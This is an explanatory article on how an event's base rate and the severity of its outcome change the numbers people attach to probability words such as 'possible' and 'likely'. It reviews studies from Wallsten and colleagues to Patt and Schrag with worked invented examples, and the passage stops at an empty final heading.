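# How base rates and severity change what probability words convey, and whether AI models should follow

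## Probability words and how their meaning is measured

A probability word is a word or phrase that expresses a chance without a number, such as "likely", "possible" or "very unlikely". Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked people what numbers they attach to these words, and the answers depend on the event as well as the word. For example, a family doctor might tell a patient, "you will possibly suffer from insomnia soon", and then say the same of deafness. The doctor may have the same chance in mind both times, but the patient can understand two different chances. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, put these two statements to adults in France, where the two conditions are about equally common.

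The base-rate effect is people's tendency to read the same word as a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, before anyone knows anything about the particular case. The severity effect is the tendency to read the word as a higher probability for the worse of two equally common outcomes. People rarely state these probabilities as numbers unprompted, so findings about both effects depend a good deal on how researchers elicit the numbers.

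### A number, a range or a curve

The simplest way to measure what a probability phrase means to people is to ask them for one number. In *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026), more than 5,000 visitors to an online quiz put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. Their answers are less precise than they look. Kucharski's post about the results, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that more than half of the answers were multiples of ten and that one person in five rounded every answer.

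A single number also leaves out the range of probabilities a word can cover, which researchers can measure by asking for a lower and an upper bound. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of what the writers meant by words such as "likely".

A range does not show how well a word fits each probability inside it. Someone who allows "possible" to cover anything from 10% to 70% probably does not think it describes 10% and 40% equally well. A membership function, a tool from fuzzy set theory, is a curve that shows how well the word describes each probability, on a scale from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit.

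Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, drew such curves for 20 graduate students. Each student saw a phrase on a computer screen above a spinner, a disc with a red and a yellow sector. The size of the yellow sector showed a probability without using a number. The student rated how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow by using a joystick to move an arrow along a line with 200 positions, from not at all on the left to very well on the right. Each phrase appeared twice with each of six spinners. Each point on the curve was the average arrow position for one spinner, rescaled so that the best-fitting spinner scored 1.

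In an invented example, a reader judges the word "possible" for five spinners. The second row lists the position where the arrow stops for each spinner. Dividing each position by the largest, 180, gives the memberships.

| Probability on the spinner | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow position | 72 | 180 | 144 | 72 | 0 |
| Membership | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The peak is the probability with the highest membership, here 30%. (Had 30% and 50% tied for first place, the peak would be their average, 40%.) The weighted mean uses the whole curve. Multiply each probability $p$ by its membership $\mu(p)$, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the memberships:

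$$W=\frac{\sum p\,\mu(p)}{\sum \mu(p)}=\frac{0.04+0.30+0.40+0.28+0}{2.6}\approx 0.39$$

So "possible" means 30% for this reader by one summary and 39% by the other, because the curve falls slowly on the high side. Two experimenters with the same data could report numbers that far apart. The range comes from the same row of the table and includes every probability with a membership above zero, which is 10% to 70%.

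The 0.8 under 50% means that 50% is a fairly good example of what this reader calls "possible", not that "possible" has an 80% chance of standing for 50%. A membership function isn't a probability distribution, so its values don't have to add up to 1 (here they add up to 2.6).

Rapoport and colleagues also tried paired comparisons, a more laborious method. The student saw two spinners at once and moved the arrow toward the one that the phrase described better, moving it further when the difference was clearer. The six spinners made fifteen pairs, and each spinner's score depended on its average margin over the others. The two methods gave similarly shaped curves for the same person, but in 52 of 100 cases the curve from direct rating was higher nearly everywhere, which makes the phrase look vaguer. When the students ranked the spinners from best to worst fit, their rankings agreed slightly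 better with the paired comparisons than with the direct ratings.

Larger studies use quicker methods. Bonnefon and Villejoubert had each participant rate ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, on a ten-point scale, then found each person's peak and averaged the peaks. Wintle and colleagues built a triangular curve from three answers per reader. If a reader answers 50, 70 and 90 for "likely", the curve rises in a straight line from zero at 50% to its peak at 70%, then falls in a straight line to zero at 90%.

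The choice of measurement method seems to make little difference for ordinary purposes. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, measured 18 expressions by asking people for single numbers, for acceptable ranges, and for the expressions that suited 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. The three methods gave closely matching results. Membership functions also predict behavior outside the rating task. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, describe an experiment in which people had to quickly pick the larger of two probabilities, some in words and some in digits. A model that used membership functions predicted the response times 70% better than a comparable model without them.

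### How vague a word is for one person

In 1986 Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each of ten phrases could stand for. The median gap between a person's two answers was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", but over 0.5 for "possible". In 1991 Hamm asked 65 people about 19 terms, and the median range was zero only for "absolutely impossible", "tossup" and "absolutely certain".

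Some of this could be carelessness. If a person answers 60% on one day and 70% on another, the word may be vague or the person may have been inattentive, and Wallsten and Budescu point out that repeated single numbers cannot distinguish the two. Curves are better evidence that the vagueness is part of how the person understands the word, because they stay similar from one session to the next. Rapoport and colleagues ran their sessions a day or two apart, and each student's curves from one session correlated with those from the next at 0.86 on average.

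Numbers are also a little vague. When people described spinners in their own terms, they used the same number for several different spinners, though for a narrower range of spinners than when they used a word.

### How much people differ

The table compares two surveys. Thimons (2026) computed the medians and spreads for Kucharski's quiz in *Tidy Tuesday*. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists the medians from Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's earlier survey of 123 people. A dash marks a phrase missing from that list.

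| Phrase | Median, 5,174 people | 10th to 90th percentile | Median, 123 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 70% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | – |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | – |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 20% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 5% |

The medians are nearly the same in both surveys, but individuals disagreed. At least one person in ten put "likely" at 60% or lower, and at least one in ten put it at 85% or higher. The respondents were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and, as Thimons notes, highly educated, so a broader public might well disagree more.

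*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles and found that, for 29 of 35 expressions, average interpretations differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Some studies presented the words on their own and others in medical, banking or gambling settings, which Vogel and colleagues list as a limitation. Beyth-Marom (1982), with political forecasters, and Brun and Teigen (1988), with students, both found that people disagreed more about most expressions in a specific context than without one, even though context might be expected to rule out some meanings. A plausible reason is that readers make different assumptions about the event itself.

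"Possible" has the least consistent meaning of the common probability words. Mosteller and Youtz noted in 1990 that some people take it literally, as any chance from 0% to 100%, while others take it to mean "barely possible" and think of rare events. The 20 students studied by Rapoport and colleagues also differed. Two methods produced 40 curves for "possible", of which 22 had a single peak, 6 rose steadily, 3 fell steadily and 9 had no clear shape. These results may understate the disagreement, because the spinners for this word ran only from 32% to 77%, so a student who thought "possible" meant 10% couldn't show it. Kucharski's quiz did not include "possible" on its own, but "realistic possibility" had the widest spread of answers among its 19 phrases. British intelligence guidance defines that phrase as a 40–50% chance.

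Rapoport and colleagues concluded that averaging curves over people is meaningless. That is too strict for some purposes, since a publisher with thousands of readers needs to know how they will interpret a word as a group. But an average can hide disagreement between people. A wide average curve for "possible" can come from a hundred people who each find the word vague, or from fifty who are sure it means 20% and fifty who are sure it means 70%. An experiment on context can avoid much of this problem by asking the same person about both events, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert did with insomnia and deafness, because that person's habits with the word then affect both answers.

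### Meaning, reading, belief and action

Suppose the doctor who says "possibly" means a 20% chance of deafness (the intended probability). The patient takes the doctor to mean 40% (the patient's reading of the word), but thinks this doctor tends to exaggerate and puts the chance at 10% (the patient's own belief about the event). The patient then books a hearing test (the action), because a test is little trouble and untreated deafness would do great harm. All four can differ without anyone being confused or irrational.

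According to Wallsten and Budescu, two experiments with very different methods found that recipients of a verbal forecast generally assigned it a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. One of the two also found that people draw broader curves for phrases someone else has chosen than for phrases they choose themselves. Listeners seem to make some allowance for not knowing the speaker's habits. This may also be why, in a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, while 70% preferred to get other people's in numbers.

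An experimenter has to word the question carefully to separate how people read a probability word from what they believe about the event. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked, "Does the doctor think the probability that you will suffer from insomnia soon is...?" and Wintle and colleagues asked what a report's writers meant. Both questions are meant to measure the reading. "What is the probability that you will suffer from insomnia?" is meant to measure the belief, and a patient who distrusts the doctor, or who already sleeps badly, should answer it differently. If answers to that question change with the event, the word may have changed its meaning for the patient, or the patient may know something about insomnia.

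Actions are an even poorer guide to what a probability word conveyed. Wallsten and Budescu write that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". A patient may have only a vague idea of the risk, but either books the test or does not. Two patients with the same reading of the word and the same belief about the risk can also act differently, because the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the chance. If a patient takes precautions against deafness but not insomnia, this does not show that "possibly" conveyed a higher chance of deafness.

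### The base-rate effect and base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect, a much better-known finding, is the failure to use base rates in probability problems. It sounds like the opposite of the base-rate effect. In a standard example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Many people put the chance at 95% because they rely on the test result and ignore how rare the disease is.

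Wallsten and Budescu define the base-rate effect as the influence of an event's perceived prior chances on how people interpret a probability expression. It differs from base-rate neglect, which distorts people's estimates of how probable the event is. One person can easily show both. They might ignore a disease's 1 in 1,000 base rate when interpreting a test result, yet take a doctor's "likely" to mean a smaller chance when the disease is rare. Base-rate neglect is an error because the problem has a right answer, but whether the base-rate effect is an error depends on how the speaker uses the word. If doctors themselves use "likely" for smaller chances when a disease is rare, a patient who reads the word that way has understood them correctly.

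## How an event's base rate changes the reading of a probability word

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) reports the main evidence for the base-rate effect, which comes from two experiments with professional weather forecasters and students. The experiments tested probability words and frequency words, such as "usually" and "rarely".

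### Forecasters reading medical statements

The weather forecasters read medical forecasts that each contained a vague expression, such as "chance", and judged how probable the event was. In rain forecasts, US forecasters may use "chance" only for 30%, 40% or 50%. Wallsten and Budescu report that the forecasters took the word to mean 39%, on average, when the forecast was about an ankle twisted in a soccer game being sprained rather than broken, which is very common. The average fell to 18% when the forecast was about severe, life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare. In a rain forecast, 18% would be closer to what they must call a "slight chance".

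The two situations differ in severity as well as rarity, since a sprain is a minor injury and the flu-shot reaction could kill. If severity raises readings even when the outcome is life-threatening, it made the gap smaller, and rarity alone would have produced a gap of more than 21 percentage points. The evidence on whether severity has that effect is mixed. The statements also differ in type, because the ankle statement is about which of two diagnoses is correct and the flu-shot statement is about whether something will happen.

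The forecasters clearly gave the word a good deal of weight, because both answers are far from the base rates. If they had ignored the word and given their own opinion, they would have answered far above 39% for the sprain, since most twisted ankles are sprained. They would have answered near zero for the flu shot, since life-threatening reactions follow far fewer than one shot in a thousand.

The experiment shows that forecasters who had used a word under a fixed definition for years did not apply that definition when they read about medicine. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that nobody can legislate what a word means. That goes a little too far, because the same forecasters may well keep to 30–50% when they read a colleague's rain forecast.

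### Students reading matched forecasts

The experiment with students separated base rates from severity much better. The students judged pairs of forecasts that were alike in content and differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. A separate group, rather than the researchers, had judged those prior probabilities. One pair was about snow in the mountains of North Carolina, in December or in October. Students gave "probable" a higher number for December. The outcome is the same in both months, so severity can't explain much of the difference, although October snow might catch more drivers unprepared.

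Wallsten and colleagues found that readings of neutral words such as "possible" and high-probability words such as "usually" rose strongly with the base rate, while readings of low-probability words such as "rarely" changed much less. The students' answers looked like "some kind of average" of the word's meaning and the base rate.

The simplest average of this kind is

$$R=(1-w)\,m+w\,b$$

where $R$ is the reading, $m$ is what the word means to the reader without any context, $b$ is the base rate and $w$ is the weight the reader gives to the base rate. The forecasters' answers give a rough idea of the weights. Suppose they believed that nine twisted ankles in ten are sprained and that practically no flu shots are life-threatening. The base rates then differ by 90 points and the readings by 21, so $w$ is about 0.23 and $m$ is about 23%. The word counted for roughly three times as much as the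 base rate. The two base rates are guesses, but the base rate gets the smaller weight as long as the forecasters thought that clearly more than half of twisted ankles are sprained.

But a plain average can't fully explain the readings. When the base rate changes from $b_1$ to $b_2$, the formula changes the reading by $w(b_2-b_1)$, whatever the word's own meaning. Every word should therefore shift by the same number of points, but the low words did not. Either readers give the base rate less weight when they see a low word, or they combine the base rate and the word's meaning in some other way.

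### Why low words might shift less

One possible reason is that words for low probabilities are closer to 0% than words for high probabilities are to 100%. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019) cites a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman in which "quite likely" meant 79% on average and "quite unlikely" meant 11%. The low phrase was therefore 11 points from 0%, while the high phrase was 21 points from 100%.

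This matters if context multiplies the odds a word conveys, as evidence does to odds in probability theory, rather than adding or subtracting percentage points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 (three to one). Suppose that moving from a rare setting to a common one multiplies the odds conveyed by any probability word by four, and that each word's usual meaning lies midway between its meanings in the two settings.

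| Usual meaning | Rare setting | Common setting | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% ("quite unlikely") | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
| 50% (a neutral word) | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
| 79% ("quite likely") | 65% | 88% | 23 points |

The context is equally strong in all three rows, but it moves the low phrase by the fewest percentage points. This probably explains part of the difference between low and high words. It may not explain all of it, because 14 points is hardly "much less" than 23.

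The number of possible outcomes can also supply a base rate. If nothing else is known, each candidate has a 50% chance in a two-way race and a 25% chance in a four-way race. Wallsten and Budescu describe four experiments in which Tsao and Wallsten (1994) found that the membership functions of probability phrases depended on whether there were two alternatives or four. Low and medium phrases were the most sensitive, which is nearly the reverse of the 1986 pattern and shows that context can affect low phrases too. Perhaps the sensitive phrases are the ones people would consider using at the base rates in question. For base rates of 25% and 50%, those would mostly be low and medium phrases.

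The number of alternatives can also matter in a way that base rates do not capture. In an election with eight candidates, one might have a 30% chance of winning and the other seven 10% each. Some people would call the leader "likely" to win, because that candidate's chance is three times any rival's. In a two-candidate race, a candidate with a 30% chance would be the underdog. Teigen (1988) studied Norwegian phrases in real-world contexts and found that both the number of alternatives and their relative likelihoods affected how people understood the phrases and which ones they chose. The probabilities that the phrases implied did not account for all of these effects.

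### Other evidence for the effect

In 1974, Pepper and Prytulak studied how context changes the meaning of frequency words. In 1979, Mapes found that the numbers physicians attached to phrases about side effects varied from one medication to another. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), and Shapiro and Wallsten (1994) later found base-rate effects similar to those in the 1986 paper. Weber and Hilton also found strong context effects that neither base rates nor severity explain.

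Willems and colleagues tried to keep base rates out of their survey of 881 Dutch speakers. They put 29 expressions into twelve everyday sentences, such as one about an unnamed hotel being fully booked, so that readers would have no strong expectations. These contexts made no consistent difference to the answers. That fits the idea that expectations about the event cause many context effects, but the support is weak because the researchers had chosen the contexts to be neutral. The answers still varied widely from person to person, so base rates can't be the only reason people disagree about these words.

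Researchers have found the effect in several settings, but reviewers cite only a few direct tests, all of them old. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, cites only the 1986 paper for the effect.

### A listener who reasons about the speaker

A listener can have a good reason to read the same word differently for different events, even if the speaker always uses the word in the same way. Think of the listener as trying to work out which probability $p$ the speaker had in mind. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence,

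$$P(p \mid \text{word, event}) \;\propto\; P(\text{word} \mid p)\times P(p \mid \text{event})$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that the speaker uses the word when holding the probability $p$. The second is the prior, or how often the speaker holds that probability for events of this kind. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two factors for each value of $p$, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.

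The prior describes the speaker's opinions, but these are connected to the event's base rate. If the speaker is well calibrated, so that events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, then the average probability they give to a kind of event equals its base rate.

In this invented example, a forecaster's probability for an event is always 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The forecaster says "possible" every time the probability is 30% or 50%, and three times in ten when it is 10% or 70%. The table shows 1,000 forecasts of a common event and 1,000 of a rare one.

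| Forecaster's probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "possible" | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | |
| Common event: all forecasts | 100 | 200 | 400 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Common event: "possible" | 30 | 200 | 400 | 90 | 720 |
| Rare event: all forecasts | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Rare event: "possible" | 210 | 200 | 80 | 6 | 496 |

The average probability behind the word "possible" is the listener's best reading. For the common event it is

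$$\frac{30\times 10\%+200\times 30\%+400\times 50\%+90\times 70\%}{720}\approx 45\%$$

and the same sum for the rare event gives about 25%. The forecaster's habits with the word are identical in both cases. The readings differ because the forecaster so often has a low probability in mind when the event is rare. At 10% the forecaster seldom says "possible", but there are so many of these forecasts that they make up 210 of the 496 uses of the word. A listener who read "possible" as the same number for both events would be wrong about at least one of them.

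This calculation also produces readings that look like averages of the word's meaning and the base rate, although the listener never averaged the two. If all four probabilities were equally common, the reading would be 40%. The base rates, which are the forecaster's average opinions, are 48% for the common event and 18% for the rare one, and both readings lie about two-thirds of the way from 40% to those rates. The pattern that Wallsten and colleagues saw in the students' answers is therefore what one would expect both from people who reason well about a speaker and from people who simply average the word's meaning with the base rate.

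The base rate has little effect on how people read a word unless the word is vague. If the forecaster said "possible" only at 30% and 50%, the readings would be 43% and 36%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8. This fits the strong shifts for neutral words, since "possible" covers a very wide range of probabilities for most people.

This account explains the difference between low and high words less easily. Suppose a forecaster always uses a low word when the probability is 10%, uses it three times in ten at 30%, and never uses it above that. The listener reads the word as about 18% for the common event and 12% for the rare one, a shift of 6 points. But the mirror image, a high word that the forecaster always uses at 70% and sometimes at 50%, shifts by only 5 points. A larger shift requires a vaguer high word. If the forecaster always uses it at 50% and 70% and sometimes at 30%,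 the readings are 56% and 45%, a shift of 11 points. So a listener of this kind would behave like the students if "usually" extends further down the scale than "rarely" extends up. Researchers could check this by drawing membership functions for the same people whose readings they measure.

### Do people reason this way?

Linguists have good reasons to think that listeners draw inferences from what a speaker could have said but didn't. *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a case in which Shiv tells Logan that a restaurant might be close. Logan infers that she thinks it is close but isn't confident, because if she had been sure, she would have said that it is close. The literal meaning of "might" does not include this, and Logan would drop the inference if he learned something that contradicted it.

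Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, built a mathematical model of how speakers choose probability words and how listeners interpret them. In the model, a word such as "might" is true whenever the probability is above some threshold, for example 10%. A listener who takes the word literally rules out every probability below the threshold and keeps their prior for those above it. The speaker tends to choose the word that would give such a listener the most accurate idea of the probability, but also favors some words over others. "Might" is still true at 95%, but the speaker will usually choose a stronger word.

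They also measured how likely people think a speaker is to use each word at each probability, which is one of the two factors in the Bayesian formula. They showed 420 people a girl asking an adult for a gumball of a particular color from a machine she was too short to see. The share of that color in the machine ranged from 0% to 100%. Participants divided 100 points among two possible replies, such as "You might get a blue one" and "You'll probably get a blue one", and a third option for anything else.

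The ratings depended on which replies were available. "Might" got high ratings over a wider range of probabilities when the other reply was "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one". Participants also had different expectations of the speaker. One expected "probably" only when more than 75% of the gumballs were the right color, while another preferred it to "might" as soon as the share passed 50%. The model reproduced the average ratings closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.88 in all 21 versions of the task. In later experiments, people changed how they interpreted a cautious or confident speaker's words after a short time with that speaker.

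This is fairly good evidence that listeners keep track of how speakers use words. But participants found every mix of gumballs about equally plausible, so the prior was flat and the result is not evidence about base rates. Schuster and Degen did not test whether people combine their expectations about the speaker with a prior that favors low or high probabilities.

### Counting the base rate twice

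A shift toward the base rate can also be a mistake. Suppose a doctor knows that 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a particular disease. The doctor examines one of them, finds some suggestive signs, and settles on 60%. The base rate is already part of that figure. In terms of odds, the doctor started at 1 to 9, and the signs multiplied the odds by 13.5:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 13.5=1.5,\qquad \frac{1.5}{1+1.5}=60\%$$

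The doctor tells the patient that the disease is "likely", and the patient correctly takes this to mean 60%. Then the patient remembers that the disease is uncommon and adjusts for it by multiplying the odds of the doctor's 60% by the odds of the base rate:

$$1.5\times\frac{1}{9}\approx 0.167,\qquad \frac{0.167}{1+0.167}\approx 14\%$$

The patient treated the doctor's conclusion as just a new piece of evidence, and so arrived at 14% when the doctor meant 60%. For a disease with a base rate of 90%, the same mistake would turn 60% into 93%.

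Adjusting for the base rate would be correct if the speaker had left it out. A laboratory technician who doesn't know how common a disease is might treat both answers as equally likely before looking at a scan. If the technician then says 60%, that number reflects only the evidence in the scan, and someone who knows that the base rate is 10% should arrive at 14%. The listener therefore has to know, or guess, what the speaker has already taken into account. Most people would expect a doctor to have considered how common a disease is, but they can't tell from a probability word alone.

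People might also make the mistake only partly. A patient who gave the base rate half its proper weight in the second calculation would multiply by the square root of the base-rate odds, which is one-third, and get 33%. An experimenter who did not know what the doctor had in mind would see nothing wrong with that answer.

### What the experiments can identify

The 1986 experiments show that base rates affect the numbers people give for probability words. Because the scenarios were matched, it is hard to attribute the shifts in the students' numbers to anything else about the events. But a careful listener and a listener who counts the base rate twice would both give higher numbers for December snow than for October snow, so the experiments can't show which kind of listener the students were.

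The forecasters judged the probability of the event, so the drop from 39% to 18% may partly reflect their own beliefs and not their reading of "chance". Nobody recorded what real speakers meant by the words either, so we can't tell whether any particular answer was too high or too low. The 18% for the flu shot may be too high, because a doctor who mentions a chance of a life-threatening reaction presumably has a far smaller risk in mind, unless something about the patient is worrying. If so, the forecasters used the base rate too little rather than counting it twice.

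Some of the shift may not involve interpreting words. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which context affected people's responses to a risk stated as exactly 30%, with no vague word to interpret.

A better experiment would record the probabilities speakers have in mind along with the words they choose. For example, when the invented forecaster says "possible" about the rare event, the average intended probability is 25%, so a listener who answers 25% has read the word correctly. A listener who works out the 25% and then multiplies its odds by the odds of the 18% base rate gets 7%. That can't be a correct reading of the forecaster's opinion, because the forecaster never says "possible" below 10%. If the question asked what the speaker thinks, not what will happen, answers outside the range in which speakers use a word would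 be strong evidence of double counting.

Researchers would also need to measure the prior, which is what listeners expect the forecaster to think before they understand any of the words. Schuster and Degen checked that their prior was flat by letting people hear an unintelligible remark about a gumball machine and asking how likely it was that the speaker was describing each of several machines. Researchers could do the same with a muffled snow forecast for October and another for December, asking people to guess what the forecaster thought. They could then combine those guesses with a record of how forecasters use "probable" to predict a reading of the word for each month. If listeners' answers matched the predictions, the base-rate effect would be a sound inference about the speaker. If the gap between the months were clearly wider than predicted, listeners would be giving the base rate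 more weight than the speaker's word warrants.

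## How the severity of an outcome changes the reading

The severity effect is harder to isolate than the base-rate effect because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so the two effects act in opposite directions. Comparing a rare, severe event with a common, mild one shows only the net of the two effects.

Take an invented reader who gives the base rate a quarter of the weight, as in the simple average used for the weather forecasters, and adds 4 points when the outcome is severe. Without any context, this reader takes "slight chance" to mean 15%. The reader believes that the base rate is 40% for an upset stomach and 4% for skin cancer. The two readings are

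$$\text{upset stomach: } 0.75\times 15\%+0.25\times 40\%\approx 21\%$$

$$\text{skin cancer: } 0.75\times 15\%+0.25\times 4\%+4\%\approx 16\%$$

Severity raised the second reading, but it was still 5 points below the first. An experimenter who ignored base rates would conclude that people read the phrase as a lower probability when the outcome is worse. The same problem affects real comparisons. Patients tend to take a "rare" chance of dying from anesthesia to be smaller than a "rare" chance of severe pneumonia after surgery, perhaps only because they think such deaths are less common.

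### From warts to skin cancer

In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton tried to separate the effect of severity from that of base rates. Participants read that a doctor had used a phrase such as "slight chance" about conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. They then estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. At first, people gave lower estimates for the more serious conditions.

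*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reports that most people gave a higher number for a slight chance of gastric disturbances than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because they thought gastric disturbances were more common. The pattern reversed when the researchers controlled for base rates. People who considered themselves equally likely to get either condition gave the higher number for skin cancer.

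Later accounts disagree about what probabilities people inferred for the most serious illnesses. Weber, the first author of the original paper, says the probabilities rose with severity and doesn't mention a fall. Wallsten and Budescu also report that, on average, people read the phrases as higher probabilities when the consequences were more severe. But Patt and Schrag write that the probabilities rose and then fell as the conditions became life-threatening, so that cancer got a lower number than conditions of intermediate severity.

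Both descriptions could be true. Suppose people who think the three conditions are equally common read "slight chance" as 10% for warts, 18% for ulcers and 14% for skin cancer. A straight line fitted to these invented numbers would rise by 2 points from each condition to the next, so a researcher could fairly report that readings increased with severity, even though they fell between ulcers and skin cancer. The two descriptions are compatible only if gastric disturbances count as mild, like warts. If they count as moderate, like ulcers, Weber's comparison contradicts the fall from moderate to severe conditions.

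A rise is better supported than a fall. Bonnefon and Villejoubert quote a passage in which Weber and Hilton proposed a "worry effect" to explain their result, and such an effect would explain higher readings. Only Patt and Schrag's summary reports a fall.

The accounts also differ on how Weber and Hilton dealt with base rates. In Patt and Schrag's version, the researchers told participants that the conditions were equally common. Some participants may not have believed this about cancer, and any remaining belief that cancer is rarer would have lowered their readings. That alone could explain a fall at the severe end. Weber instead describes people who already thought their own chances of the two conditions were equal. They would not have had to accept an implausible claim, but they may be unusual, because someone who expects skin cancer as much as an upset stomach may worry about cancer more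 than most people do.

Weber and Hilton found context effects that they could not attribute to severity or base rates. This is a reason for caution about any severity effect measured with only a few illnesses, because illnesses differ in many other ways. For example, patients may think that doctors can predict ulcers better than cancer, or that doctors mention cancer only when they have found something worrying.

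### Holding the base rate equal

Comparing equally common outcomes avoids some of these problems. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment compared insomnia and deafness, which each had an incidence of about 4% in France in 2000. All 810 adults in the final sample considered deafness the worse news. The average peak of the curves for "possibly" was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 6 to 9 points.

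The researchers had excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse. This makes sense in a test of severity, since for these people insomnia was the severe outcome. But the average shift in the whole group may have been smaller. If the excluded people had shown an equally large shift in the other direction, the average for all 941 would have been

$$\frac{810\times 8-131\times 8}{941}\approx 5.8\text{ points}$$

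Participants may also have thought deafness was rarer than insomnia, even though the two have equal incidence. They were 31 on average, and most had probably met more people with insomnia than people who had recently gone deaf. If so, the base-rate effect would have lowered their readings for deafness, and the true severity effect would be larger than 8 points.

Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, controlled for base rates more directly. They kept the event the same and changed only its consequences, which depended on whether it affected a low island or a high one. Because the event is the same, its base rate can't explain a difference between the two versions. This holds only if readers apply the probability word to the event itself. Readers who applied it to the resulting disaster would have reason to give a lower number for the high island, where the event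 might do no damage.

In all three of their studies, with 101, 83 and 191 participants, people read the words as higher probabilities when the consequences were worse. This included the second study, in which participants had to retell the forecast to a friend.

Harris and Corner reported the size of the effect as partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to severity with the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained:

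$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{severity}}}{SS_{\text{severity}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS$ stands for a sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. The values for the three studies were 0.081, 0.087 and 0.04. In the first study, severity accounted for about 8% of the variation left after setting aside any other factors in the analysis. If each study compared two groups, these values correspond to $F$ statistics of roughly 8.7, 7.7 and 7.9. Results that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred studies if severity had no effect.

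### The hurricane and the snow flurries

These experiments tested only listeners. Patt and Schrag also studied speakers, and their listeners shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers gave each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four short surveys, with about 38 students per version.

Half of the students played a television weather forecaster in Boston on September 8. In one version, a very powerful hurricane near Bermuda might hit land near the city, with winds of over 100 miles per hour and extensive flooding. In the other, a cold front might bring a few snow flurries. In both versions, the students read that the National Weather Service estimated the chance at 10% and that they, as the forecaster, believed this estimate. They then chose one of seven terms to use on air, from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain". The terms came from the scale used by the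 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. On that scale, 10% is the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

The students had the same 10% chance in mind for both events but tended to use stronger words for the severe one, the hurricane. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both, but more students chose "medium likelihood", "likely" or "very likely" for the hurricane, and more chose one of the two weakest terms for the flurries.

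The other students played viewers. They read that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose one of seven probability ranges. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries, and several put the hurricane below 1%. The differences between the two events were statistically significant for both speakers and listeners ($p<0.01$). However, with 38 students spread over seven options, some options can have had only a few answers.

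Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the chance of severe events and that listeners expect this and allow for it. But the students may also have thought some of the events were more common than others, and the survey did not ask about that. The malaria experiment that Windschitl and Weber published in 1999 suggests how this could affect speakers' choice of words. People were told that a traveler had exactly a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria, and they had to describe that chance in words. They tended to use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" if the destination was Calcutta, where the disease seemed more common, and "quite unlikely" if it was Honolulu.

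Unless the students thought hurricanes in Boston and September snow were about equally rare, only one half of the experiment is good evidence about severity. If they thought the hurricane was rarer, the base rate should have led the speakers to use weaker words for it. The speakers used stronger ones, so severity must have outweighed rarity. But rarity could fully explain why the listeners gave lower numbers for the hurricane. If the students instead thought the snow was rarer, which is quite possible, rarity could explain why the speakers used weaker words for the snow, but not why the listeners gave lower numbers for the hurricane.

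The listeners estimated the chance of the event itself, so their answers may also reflect their own beliefs about hurricanes. The speakers' answers don't have this problem, because the survey gave them the probability to express.

In *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?*, Juanchich and Villejoubert also found that the phrases speakers chose in a legal setting varied with the accused person's perceived propensity to be guilty, as well as with the stated probability of guilt. They did not test severity, but their finding makes it more plausible that severity could affect speakers' words too.

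### What speakers' habits imply for listeners

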